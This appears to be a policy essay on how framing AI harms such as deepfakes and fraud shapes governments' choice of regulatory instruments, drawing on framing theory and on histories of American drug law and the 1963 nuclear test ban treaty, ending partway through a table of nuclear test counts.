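# How the framing of AI harms shapes which regulatory instruments governments choose

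## Frames, harms and regulatory instruments

Framing means selecting some features of a problem over others when describing it. Scholars of politics and communication study framing because a description of a harm usually implies who caused it and what a government should do about it. Governments respond to harms with regulatory instruments, which are legal tools such as bans, licences, tests before sale, disclosure duties, liability and taxes. One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that if the public knows it mainly as a source of fraud, lost jobs and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, sound or video), governments will ban particular products and uses but leave companies free to build ever more capable models.

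A fake sexual image shows how framing could affect the choice of regulatory instrument. Suppose a student makes one of a classmate with a phone app, and the app runs on an image model that another company released for general use. A prosecutor may see the student's crime and want a law against making or sharing such images. A consumer-protection official may see a defective product and want safeguards in the app or a ban on selling it. Someone who studies image models may focus on the decision to release a model that can turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and ask for tests before release or limits on the training data. None of these people has the facts wrong. A legislature could act on all three accounts, but its time is limited, and it may well act only on the one it hears most.

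### Frames and causal stories

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman gives a widely used definition. People frame a subject when they pick out some of its features and make them "more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in what they say or write. In his account, a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text need not do all four. His example is American news coverage of foreign civil wars during the cold war, which presented the war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

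What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it contains. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, either war now or sanctions now with war likely later. Politicians and journalists argued hard over that choice, but almost nobody in the mainstream argued for negotiation, so the public heard little of it and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. A debate over whether to jail people who make fake nudes or ban the apps they use could be just as heated and still never consider regulating the underlying AI model.

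Political scientist Deborah Stone's article "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989) sorts accounts of a harm by whether anyone directed the action and whether anyone intended the result. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* illustrates the four resulting kinds of cause. A hurricane is an accidental cause. Cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm are an intentional one. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with an unintended result, as when a 2001 American school law led teachers to drill pupils for tests and neglect art and music. A mechanical cause is a machine, or a person acting like one, that carries out what somebody else designed. For example, officials blamed the slow correction of Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 on a flaw in the alert system.

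In the case of the fake image, the student is an intentional cause. The app is a mechanical cause, since it does what its makers built it to do. The company that released the model looks like an inadvertent cause, more careless than malicious. A commentator who thinks the technology was bound to arrive describes the harm as an accident that requires nobody to change. According to the MIT course notes *Science, Politics, & Environmental Policy*, Stone argues that policymakers can always choose which cause in a long chain to address, and that different choices "locate the responsibility and burden of reform differently".

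### Target groups and the language of risk

Causal stories assign blame for a harm, but officials also consider what voters think of the people a rule would affect. Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, sorted these groups by political power and public image, and predicted different policy tools for each combination. Powerful groups with a good image, such as business and scientists, get training, incentives and self-regulation. If those fail, officials turn to standards and charges that carry no stigma, and seldom use force. Powerful groups with a bad image, such as the rich, face laws that tend to be vague and are less burdensome than they appear. Weak groups that people like, especially children, receive symbolic gestures, advice and paternalistic prohibitions. Weak groups that people dislike, such as criminals, receive more punishment than the problem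 requires.

AI fits easily into this scheme. A man who makes fake nudes of a neighbour belongs with the criminals however he is described. An AI company may be seen as a national asset or as a corporation with too much power, but it is powerful either way. The theory therefore predicts harsh rules for users and mild ones for developers. The claim about deepfakes and fraud is meant to explain the same pattern, but power alone might produce it.

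It is unclear how far to trust the theory. Schneider and Ingram admitted that nobody had studied how elected officials see these groups, so their chart of who belongs where reflected the views of a hypothetical official. Two decades later, in *Social Construction and Policy Design* (2014), Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues counted 111 empirical applications, which shows that the theory is widely used but not how often its predictions came true. They also reported two standing criticisms, that the theory neglects institutions and that it does not clearly explain what drives a group's image.

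In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski argued that "risk", a seemingly neutral word that lawmakers in the United States and the European Union had adopted for AI's harms, brings "policy baggage" from the fields where risk regulation developed. Regulators who think in terms of risk usually assume that people will adopt the technology, and try to fix its problems. They are worse at handling harms that can't be counted, such as an affront to dignity. They can pass off political choices as technical ones, and they rarely compensate anyone. Lighter forms of risk regulation also lack the feedback of tort law, which lets injured people sue and so can bring each new kind of injury before a judge.

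Kaminski uses "risk regulation" to cover several approaches, including the heavy cost calculations of American agencies from the 1960s to the 1980s, environmental reviews that open a project to public scrutiny, a British practice of sending inspectors where the danger is greatest, voluntary management standards for companies, and precautionary bans. Framing a harm as a risk therefore narrows the choice of instruments but still leaves several available. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes the related argument that policymakers who see AI as an ordinary tool in human hands turn to incremental safeguards, liability after the event and rules for each sector. Both works argue that certain frames fit certain instruments. They make it plausible that a frame influences which instrument lawmakers choose, but neither tests whether lawmakers would have chosen differently under another frame.

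### A grid of point and force

Journalists have described both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, but the first concerns biased automated decisions and the second catastrophes. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, uses them to show that the phrase "AI law" conveys little, and distinguishes laws by the harm they address, their timing and the actor they target. A simpler grid is enough to compare AI with medicines or tobacco. It classifies rules by their point of control (where they act) and their force (how much they demand). From weakest to strongest, the levels of force are disclosure, compliance with a standard, prior approval and a ban.

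| Point of control | What the rule acts on | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Training, computing power, work inside laboratories | California's SB 53 makes large developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) publish their safety frameworks | Disclosure |
| Release | The step from the laboratory to the public | A drug company needs a regulator's permission before it sells a new medicine | Approval |
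| Product | What companies may sell, and how they design it | California's AI Transparency Act makes developers of generative AI enable digital watermarks, which mark content as machine-made | Standard |
| Use | What people do with a technology that stays legal to build and own | Nearly all American states prohibit sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent | Ban |
| Compensation | Payment after harm | An injured person sues a developer for damages | Depends on what the victim must prove and can recover |

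How early a rule intervenes and how forceful it is vary separately. SB 53 acts very early, on the companies that build the largest models, but mainly requires them to publish documents and report serious incidents, with civil penalties if they do not. State laws on sexual deepfakes act late, after someone has made or shared an image, and ban the act outright. A rule on developers is therefore not always strict, and a ban is not always far-reaching, though people often assume otherwise. A ban on apps that make fake nude images, like those several governments took up in 2025 and 2026, is as forceful as a product rule can be, but it places no new limits on training image models. A licence to train large models would be both early and strong.

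Some rules don't fit the grid well. A duty on websites to take down an image acts after the harm has begun, as compensation does, but involves no payment. Ranking instruments by force is also imprecise, since a demanding standard can cost a company more than an approval that the regulator grants to every applicant who completes a form. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) uses a broader scheme from the political scientist Christopher Hood, which groups a government's tools by the resource they rely on: information, formal authority, money, or the state's own staff and institutions. Formal authority alone ranges from binding laws to strategies and action plans.

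This grid makes the claim about deepfakes and fraud precise enough to test. If the claim is right, everyday harms push governments, often strongly, towards the product and use rows, while the development row stays empty or contains only disclosure.

### Five routes from frame to instrument

The simplest way a frame shapes regulation is by assigning blame, because lawmakers write rules for whoever the frame holds responsible. People seem to blame those closest to the harm. *The Food Warden* gave participants a scenario about a synthetic-biology product for use with meat, in which children fell ill. Most blamed the retailer rather than the technology's developers. One possible explanation, according to the study, is that the quality of the meat was the proximate cause of the illness and so drew attention before more distal causes. The study also hypothesises that people consider more distant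 causes when they ask who should prevent the next case. If so, a scandal would favour use bans, while a calmer discussion of prevention would favour rules on developers.

The way a problem is described can also shift blame, though perhaps only slightly. *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power* reports an experiment with nearly 1,600 people on the cost and complexity of health care. The control group gave patients an average blame score of 2.33. Those who read an account centred on unaffordability gave them 2.05, a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Those who read the prevailing narrative gave them 2.48, a difference from the control group too small to distinguish from chance. These scores do not show whether a shift in blame changes support for a particular law.

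Jurisdiction also influences the choice of instrument, though less visibly. In the United States Congress, the judiciary committees deal with crime, the commerce committees with consumer products and the armed services committees with defence, so the description of a problem helps to decide which committee handles it. Officials then use the powers they already have. Kaminski's account of AI law contains two examples. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American agency that writes technical standards and has no power to ban anything, produced a framework for managing AI risks. The European Commission based its draft AI Act on the Union's existing product safety law. In neither case is it clear that the description came first, because a politician who wants a mild rule can send the matter to an agency with limited powers and choose a description to fit afterwards.

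The framing of a harm affects development control most directly by determining what must be proved and by whom. If the harm is a crime, a prosecutor must show what one person did and meant to do. If it is a product defect, someone must show a fault in the design. Under risk regulation, officials must estimate how likely and how large the harm is. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined American state committees' reports on AI and found that policymakers described it as a transformative technology whose dangers regulation could fix. They treated harms as more individual than systemic, and reduced algorithmic bias to a requirement that developers assess their models' risks. The study describes an alternative, the precautionary principle, which shifts the burden of proof to a technology's promoters, who would have to show what benefits justify its spread.

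The difference between a measured-risk standard and a precautionary one is largest for harms that have not happened yet. A deepfake victim can show a court the picture, but a model that has not been trained has no victims yet. If the law requires measured injury, a rule on training will look premature however serious the danger is. Under a precautionary standard, the same lack of evidence counts against the developer. Advocates of development control therefore weaken their case considerably when they accept the language of measured risk.

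Framing also affects the choice of instrument by shaping coalitions. The political scientist Theodore Lowi held that each type of policy produces its own pattern of participation, with many competing groups involved in regulation and small elites involved in distributing benefits, as Schneider and Ingram explain in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools* (1990). A frame that suggests a type of policy therefore helps determine who takes part. Fake nudes of schoolgirls can bring together parents, schools and police, and a rule against the people who make them puts little burden on the largest technology firms. Those firms would immediately oppose a rule on training AI models, and its benefits would be spread across the whole public, which often leaves no particular group to push for such a rule. Schneider and Ingram's 1993 article describes this imbalance in policies that burden well-regarded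 businesses. The firms fight the burden vigorously, and the remote beneficiaries give less support than expected because they are unsure that the rule would work.

Coalitions also shape frames, because groups with money and access promote the frames that suit them. Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", a record of which interests competed to dominate it. Where the same lobby produced both the frame and the rule, a correlation between them is weak evidence that either influenced the other.

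Finally, a partial remedy can end the demand for more. Schneider and Ingram noted that symbolic policies let elected leaders show great concern without spending anything, and that officials facing unpopular but powerful groups prefer measures the public believes to be burdensome. The frame determines what counts as a solution. The 1963 treaty under which the signatories stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air but continued underground came close to solving the problem of fallout, but was only a small step if the problem was the arms race. Similarly, a ban on "nudify" apps may satisfy people who worried about fake nudes, leaving the broader debate about model release without its most sympathetic victims.

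But a first law does not always reduce the pressure for a second. Schneider and Ingram's theory includes what Pierce and colleagues describe as a feed-forward effect, in which existing policy shapes later politics. A modest statute can create an office with staff and a list of complaints, as well as organised beneficiaries who want it to do more. To learn whether a partial remedy settles the matter or leads to further demands, researchers need to look at what campaigners and legislators did next in each case.

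### Separating the frame from the harm

Frames and harms tend to appear together, which makes it difficult to test whether the frame affects the choice of instrument. A legislature that hears about fake nudes and bans making them may be responding to the frame or just to the harm itself. Early controls are also hard to attribute to framing. *Mapping AI Policy* argues that prevention is worth more when a harm is hard to reverse or too fast for a remedy to arrive in time, and that rules which respond afterwards let society learn when harms are slower and easier to mend. On that reasoning, a sensible government would regulate a possible catastrophe at the laboratory and a defamatory video in the courts, however people framed them.

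Still, the harm alone rarely dictates one instrument. Schneider and Ingram gave the example of infant mortality, which almost everyone wants to reduce. A government could pay for the health care of women with high-risk pregnancies, order cuts in the carcinogens that presumably raise the danger, or make drug and alcohol use in pregnancy a crime. Each option has a plausible causal logic, but pregnant women are beneficiaries under the first and suspects under the third. Framing can therefore influence the choice of instrument, as can other forces, including organised interests, constitutional limits and the ready-made drafts that legislators copy from one another.

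The strongest evidence therefore comes from studies that vary the frame while keeping the harm fixed, which experiments do best. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same average result, but only 22 per cent preferred the certain option when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

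That experiment changed only the wording, whereas political frames usually change the considerations as well. Survey work by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock, which Entman also cites, is a closer parallel. A majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. But these respondents were answering a questionnaire that gave them only one side, and in a real dispute the opposing frame is usually easy to find. Entman himself acknowledged that someone with firm views on civil liberties might reject mandatory testing however the question was worded.

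Comparisons between countries are closer to actual lawmaking. Two governments may describe the same crop, drug or image model differently, but they also have different courts, industries and agencies, any of which could explain why their rules differ. Comparisons over time keep the country the same. *Beyond Deservingness* compares the US Congress's debates on poverty in 1964 to 1968 with those of 1981 to 1996, and relates two very different sets of policies to the way members framed the problem. But the periods are thirteen years apart, and the economy and members' experience of the earlier programmes had changed along with the frame.

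Policy sometimes diverges from the way the news frames a harm. *Measles, Media and Memory* applies Stone's categories to decades of coverage in two newspapers with different politics. Reporters first treated measles as an accident of nature, then blamed ignorance and budget cuts, and finally blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation about vaccines. The study interprets this as a drift towards a conservative kind of story, while vaccination policy grew more liberal, with a larger federal role and wider local powers to require the vaccine. This is a good reason not to infer policy from news coverage, but the divergence is less clear than it looks, because a power to require vaccination fits a story about people who refuse it, regardless of how the story and the policy are labelled politically.

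In a review of research on how ideas shape policy, the sociologist John Campbell (2002) complained that studies often explain the mechanism poorly. He wanted researchers to identify the people who carried an idea into policymaking and the institutions that gave them more or less influence. For the choice of regulatory instruments, this means looking for records of a bill that changed its target after its sponsors changed their description of the harm, a committee that gained or lost jurisdiction because of such a change, or a campaign that stopped asking for more once it had won a narrow ban.

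## Medicines, 1906–1992: from labels to approval before sale

The history of American drug law includes the kind of record Campbell asked for, of a bill whose target changed after a new complaint replaced its sponsor's original one. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. Congress passed his bill in 1962 without its main provisions on patents and prices, as a law about safety and proof that drugs work. Congress had made a similar change in 1938, when it responded to a mass poisoning by adding a review of new drugs to a bill about labels, advertising and seizures.

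### The 1906 Act and deception

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 treated a bad medicine mainly as a fraud on the buyer. It prohibited interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded food, drink and drugs, and the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), enforced it. Companies could sell a drug without prior approval, as the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part I* (2024) explains. According to *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018), a speech about the law that later replaced the 1906 Act, Harvey Wiley, the chemist who ran the Bureau, expected his staff to find violations by testing products and explain them to the makers, who would then correct them. In 1916 the Bureau tested Clark Stanley's snake-oil liniment and found mostly mineral oil. Stanley paid a $20 fine, as Noema's *We Need An FDA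 For Artificial Intelligence* recounts.

Under the 1906 Food and Drugs Act, officials could not stop the sale of a drug, however lethal, if it met its own standard of strength and its label was not false, as the law professor David Cavers noted in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. False labels were also hard to challenge. The Supreme Court held in 1911 that the ban on misbranding did not cover claims about what a drug could cure. Congress extended the ban to such claims the next year, but only if they were both false and fraudulent. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics, was acquitted, although a diabetic who took it in place of insulin would die. In another case, the government spent ten years and $75,000 to remove tuberculosis claims from the label of a product that was originally a horse liniment.

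Legislators in 1906 knew of a stronger instrument. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that Congress had created something like a gatekeeping power over vaccines in 1902. The deception frame may help to explain why medicines got a weaker rule, but people with a stake in that frame also promoted it. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) weighs the usual public-interest account of the 1906 Act against capture by industry and manipulation of information by federal officials.

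### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

In March 1933 a small group, mostly FDA officials, began to write a replacement for the 1906 law. Cavers was one of the group's outside advisers. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill that June. It covered advertising and cosmetics, and it would have let officials seize a drug that was dangerous when taken as the label directed. It did not require anyone to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The group had instructions to keep the FDA a policing body that acted after a violation, and Cavers thought a more ambitious scheme would have failed in Congress. He also doubted that the science of the day could support a comprehensive licensing system.

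FDA officials could not legally spend public money on lobbying, so they put together an exhibition of harmful and worthless products that they could not act against under the old law. A newspaper columnist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". Even so, the bill stalled in Congress for four years. Makers of patent medicines fought the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once, publishers worried about advertising revenue, and apple growers wanted the courts to review limits on pesticide residues.

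In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 15 states. Sulfanilamide was a valuable new treatment for streptococcal infections. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it on animals or looked up the solvent in the medical literature. The company sent out 633 shipments. Many of the dead were children with sore throats, who suffered for one to three weeks as their kidneys failed (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

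Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the product. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and the unrecovered gallons had caused the deaths. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, put the toll at at least 73, while *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) gives 105.

The legal ground for the seizures was misbranding, not toxicity. "Elixir" properly meant a solution containing alcohol, and this one contained none, so officials could bring the charge against Massengill. If the company had used the word "solution", the FDA would have had no case. Massengill paid fines totalling $26,100, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*.

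The firm's owner and the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, told competing causal stories about the deaths. The owner said that his chemists had made no error, had met a legitimate demand and could not have foreseen the result, which in Stone's terms is an accident. Campbell blamed the law. He said that companies were releasing new and relatively untried drugs almost daily and that the deaths would continue until Congress acted. The Secretary of Agriculture's report, as MDDUS describes it, also presented the deaths as avoidable and as a reason to change the law. Campbell also reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had already killed and blinded people and was still doing so. Those injuries had not led to a rule on new drugs. The elixir deaths were a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that put the problem on the agenda, and officials already had an explanation ready.

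Copeland responded with a short separate bill that barred a company from selling a new drug across state lines until the Secretary of Agriculture issued a notice finding it "not unsafe for use". Congress enacted a more detailed version with a weaker default in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company could sell its drug unless officials refused its application within 60 days, which they could extend to 180. The application included safety tests, a list of ingredients, a description of the manufacturing methods, samples and the proposed label. Officials could refuse it, after a hearing, if the tests were inadequate or did not show the drug to be safe, if the manufacturing methods were unsound, or if they had too little information to judge. A drug under study by qualified experts could be exempt from the procedure.

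Historians often explain laws like this one as a reaction to catastrophe, in which a dramatic event rouses public opinion and the outcry forces politicians to regulate. Carpenter and Gisela Sin took up this "tragedy narrative" in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 Act. Cavers's account only partly supports the narrative. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries, and Cavers suspected that few Americans knew about the new law even after it passed. Women's organisations and a handful of legislators had done most of the work of getting it passed.

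But the disaster did change the instrument. In 1933 the drafters had thought they could not get licensing. In May 1938 the Senate passed Copeland's new-drug bill without debate, before the apple growers' last fight over the main bill. The existing draft explains why Congress had a bill to work with within months of the deaths, but not why it chose to review new drugs, because the draft contained no such review. Congress did not have to choose review because of the deaths. It could have settled for the power to seize dangerous drugs, which was already in the bill. But Cavers saw that this power might not have prevented the deaths, and review before sale made sense to people who were asking how to prevent another such disaster.

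### Kefauver's bill and thalidomide

Kefauver chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, and his hearings concerned competition and prices. Witnesses and documents showed that many broad-spectrum antibiotics from different makers had cost the same, $5.10 for sixteen tablets, for almost a decade. About 1,300 companies made drugs, but 22 of them dominated the market (Wilkening, 2021). Kefauver also objected to extravagant advertising, which he thought misled patients, according to the FDA's history.

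His draft bill would have denied a patent to a modified version of an existing drug unless the new molecule worked significantly better. It would also have let any company make and sell a patented drug after three years, in return for royalties. Neither provision survived. The industry fought the bill, and all of it seemed doomed until news of thalidomide arrived, MDedge reports.

Thalidomide was a sedative sold in many countries. Pregnant women also took it for morning sickness, and it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. The Merrell company had applied to sell it in the United States under the 1938 Act. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's newest reviewer, got the file because her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill, as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) relates. It was her second application. Merrell could have started selling the drug if she had not objected within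 60 days, but she kept asking for better evidence. Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, which is critical of the FDA, points out that the agency never rejected the drug and was still reviewing it when the birth defects came to light.

The 1938 Act let companies give unapproved drugs to investigators, and in practice nobody supervised the tests, according to the Cato Institute's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. About 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial. The FDA ties 17 American births of deformed infants to the drug, while Cato counts 12 victims.

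Kefauver reintroduced his bill with provisions that FDA staff had written to prevent another thalidomide. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it, whereas previously they could sell it if the FDA had not objected.

The FDA also gained control over testing on people. Carpenter and Ezell describe the system that grew from these powers. A company tests a molecule on animals and registers it with the FDA as an investigational new drug before giving it to humans. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials test safety and efficacy in patients. The company then submits the results and its manufacturing data in an enormous dossier, and officials decide whether it may sell the drug. Their power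 to refuse gives them influence over every earlier stage, because a company that ignores their views on how to run a trial may be turned down, and will probably need their goodwill for its next product as well. Most of the system's cost comes from the experiments rather than the decision. On the grid of point and force, the 1938 Act had created a mild release control, which the 1962 law made much stronger and extended back into development.

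The thalidomide news is the clearest case in the history of medicines of a new frame changing a bill while it was before the legislature. The sponsor, the industry and the agency were the same before and after the news, so it is a better test of framing than most comparisons between countries. But the frame changed as legislators learned of thousands of injured babies, and they might have demanded stricter testing however anyone had described the injuries.

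The safety frame rescued the bill, but without its patent provisions. It was not the only reason they were dropped, because industry opposition had already put them in trouble. The FDA's part in the drafting also mattered, because an agency with scientists and no power over prices was likely to write rules about evidence. In his history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter found that it had long and shrewdly avoided questions of drug prices, as Kathleen Boozang notes in a review for Jotwell.

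The efficacy requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, because proof that the drug helped people sleep would not have protected the children it injured. The requirement makes more sense as an answer to Kefauver's older complaint about exaggerated advertising. It also suited FDA officials, who in principle already considered effectiveness when they judged whether a drug was safe enough. So part of the final law came from people who had wanted it before the disaster and used the disaster to get it.

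According to Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*, Carpenter disputes the idea that catastrophe was, in his phrase, "the mother of U.S. pharmaceutical policy". He gives more weight to the reputation that FDA officials built with doctors, scientists and politicians over decades. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes the same history as one of officials exploiting opportunities to expand their influence. Carpenter and Ezell add that review before sale depended on advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials, as well as on particular crises. These explanations leave room for framing, but a smaller role than the tragedy narrative implies. Competent staff and usable tests made approval possible, and the disasters won the votes to require it. The safety frame's effect is clearest in what it left out, since a bill about dangerous pills could pass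 without addressing patents.

Nachlis (2018) argues in *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* that each drug scare strengthened control before sale, while control after sale stayed weak. Between the 1940s and the 1980s, officials repeatedly tried to curb the use of tranquillisers, sedatives and stimulants. At times, between a sixth and a quarter of Americans took these drugs in a given year. The efforts mostly failed because the FDA had already approved the drugs and had little power over how doctors prescribed them. The scares had led Congress to focus on whether a drug should reach the market rather than on overuse after approval.

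### AIDS and the cost of delay

The same history gave officials a strong reason to be slow. As Nachlis explains, a regulator who lets a deadly drug through can expect punishment from the public and Congress. Patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify. AIDS activists changed that in the 1980s, because they were the patients and they said the FDA's delays were killing them. In October 1988 the protest group ACT UP demonstrated at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

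In 1992 the FDA issued rules for accelerated approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening illnesses. Officials could approve such a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In cancer, for example, a trial can measure whether tumours shrink long before it can show whether patients live longer. The company had to confirm the benefit afterwards. The delay frame therefore left the FDA's veto in place but reduced the evidence needed for approval, and moved some of the proof to the period after sale, when the agency was weakest. Follow-up studies in general have a poor record. According to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite, companies had promised 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled 26 of them five years later.

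It is hard to say how much of this the activists achieved alone. Drug companies also wanted quicker decisions, and in the same year Congress passed a law under which they pay fees to help fund FDA reviews in exchange for faster work. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes patient groups and pharmaceutical investors both complaining about slow approval. The industry had united against Kefauver's patent provisions, but it agreed with dying patients that approval should be faster.

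Proposals for an "FDA for AI" borrow the approval stage of drug regulation. They would require tests before release and, as AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* puts it, place the burden on companies to vet their systems. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this approach fits the most capable systems yet, because a drug is a stable molecule with side effects that officials know how to measure, while users can modify an AI model after approval, thieves can steal it before release, and nobody has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Opponents also apply the argument about delay to AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contends that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a treatment.

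## Nuclear testing, 1954–1996: fallout and the partial ban

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the open air but let them continue underground. All three went on testing new weapons underground until the early 1990s. Of the older cases, this one most closely matches the claim that the framing of AI harms shapes which regulatory instruments governments choose, because the public feared contamination and governments banned the kind of test that caused it.

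### Castle Bravo and the fallout campaign

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after a nuclear explosion, contaminated hundreds of people, including Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The fishermen were working 85 miles from the test site (Paul Boyer, *From Activism to Apathy*, 1984). One of them died that September.

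*Political Fallout*, by the historian Toshihiro Higuchi, describes how Japanese authorities then tried to calm the public by checking the catch against the strictest radiation standards, with support from the US government and the tuna industry. They hoped to prove that the fish was safe, but they found more contaminated tuna, and the country panicked. Housewives led much of the antinuclear movement that followed.

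The American and British governments wanted to keep fallout separate from the question of a test ban. They backed a United Nations committee with a purely technical brief and commissioned reports from eminent scientists at home. The two national reports, published in June 1956, were both reassuring about genetic damage but disagreed strongly about whether strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, would cause cancer. Campaigners in both countries used this disagreement to demand that testing stop as a precaution. The precautionary principle likewise allows scientific uncertainty to be a reason for a ban.

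Strontium-90 suited a public campaign well because it is chemically similar to calcium and so passes from grass to milk and into children's bones and teeth. In 1958 a group of St Louis physicians began collecting baby teeth to measure the strontium in them, and by 1970 they had gathered 300,000, according to *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* (Knox, 2025). Levels rose most sharply in periods of heavy testing, although the city is more than a thousand miles from the Nevada test site. Knox, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against renewed testing, credits evidence of this kind with persuading leaders to sign the 1963 treaty. The survey had produced only early results by then, so it was probably one influence among several.

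In 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) had launched its campaign a few months earlier with a large advertisement in the *New York Times*. A later advertisement showed the baby doctor Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." SANE wanted much more than clean milk, and speakers at its May 1960 rally in New York called for an end to the nuclear arms race. But antinuclear activists increasingly centred their case on contaminated milk and children, which affected what a government could do to satisfy them.

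By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the existing pause in testing to continue. Boyer adds that opposition to tests grew when relations with the Soviet Union improved and weakened when they were tense, so fear of the Soviet Union sometimes outweighed fear of fallout.

### The moratorium and the treaty

The pause had begun in November 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing. During it, residents of places such as Minnesota and Wales checked their own food and drink for radioactivity. Higuchi recounts that they found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and that officials had to admit how little science supported their assurances.

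American opponents of arms control were working on an engineering solution. They had already borrowed the language of pollution to promise a "clean bomb" that would produce less fallout. During the moratorium they developed ways to explode weapons deep underground, where the rock would trap the debris. This is some of the best evidence that the frame affected the choice of instrument. When the problem was framed as contamination, people who wanted more tests could accept the public's complaint and offer to fix it, but that offer would not have satisfied anyone who objected to the weapons themselves.

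The Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. The nuclear powers set off 178 explosions in 1962, more than in any other year. The Soviet Union, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October.

The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) bans its parties from carrying out nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It bans explosions "in any other environment", which in practice means underground, only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Parties also promise not to help anyone else carry out a prohibited test, and they may withdraw on three months' notice. The treaty does not limit how many weapons a country builds or how powerful they are.

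In the preamble, the governments call general disarmament their principal aim and say they will keep negotiating to end all tests, but they also say they want to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". Historians have usually treated the treaty as a first step in arms control. Higuchi argues that it was also an environmental agreement, and one of the first to deal with a truly global, human-caused problem. He attributes the treaty to a "politics of risk", a worldwide struggle over how uncertain the science was, how much harm people should have to accept and what governments should do about it.

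The treaty was more successful as an environmental agreement. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, but both eventually stopped under international pressure. China carried out the last known atmospheric test in 1980, and no country that has declared itself a nuclear power since then has conducted one.

A ban on testing belongs in the development row of the grid of point and force, because governments test weapons to improve them. Fear of contamination therefore produced a strong rule at an early point of control, but the rule covered only one method of testing, and designers could still use another.

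### Test counts before and after 1963

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's table *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* breaks down nuclear tests by country, year and environment. The totals below leave out the two bombs dropped on Japan, and each yearly rate is the total divided by the number of calendar years in the period.

| Country and period | Open air or under water | Underground | Total | Tests per year |
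|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–1962 | 211 | 89 | 300 | 16.7 |
| United States, 1963 | 4 | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| United States, 1964–1992 | 0 | 683 | 683 | 23.6 |
| Soviet Union, 1949–1962 | 219 | 2 | 221 | 15.8 |
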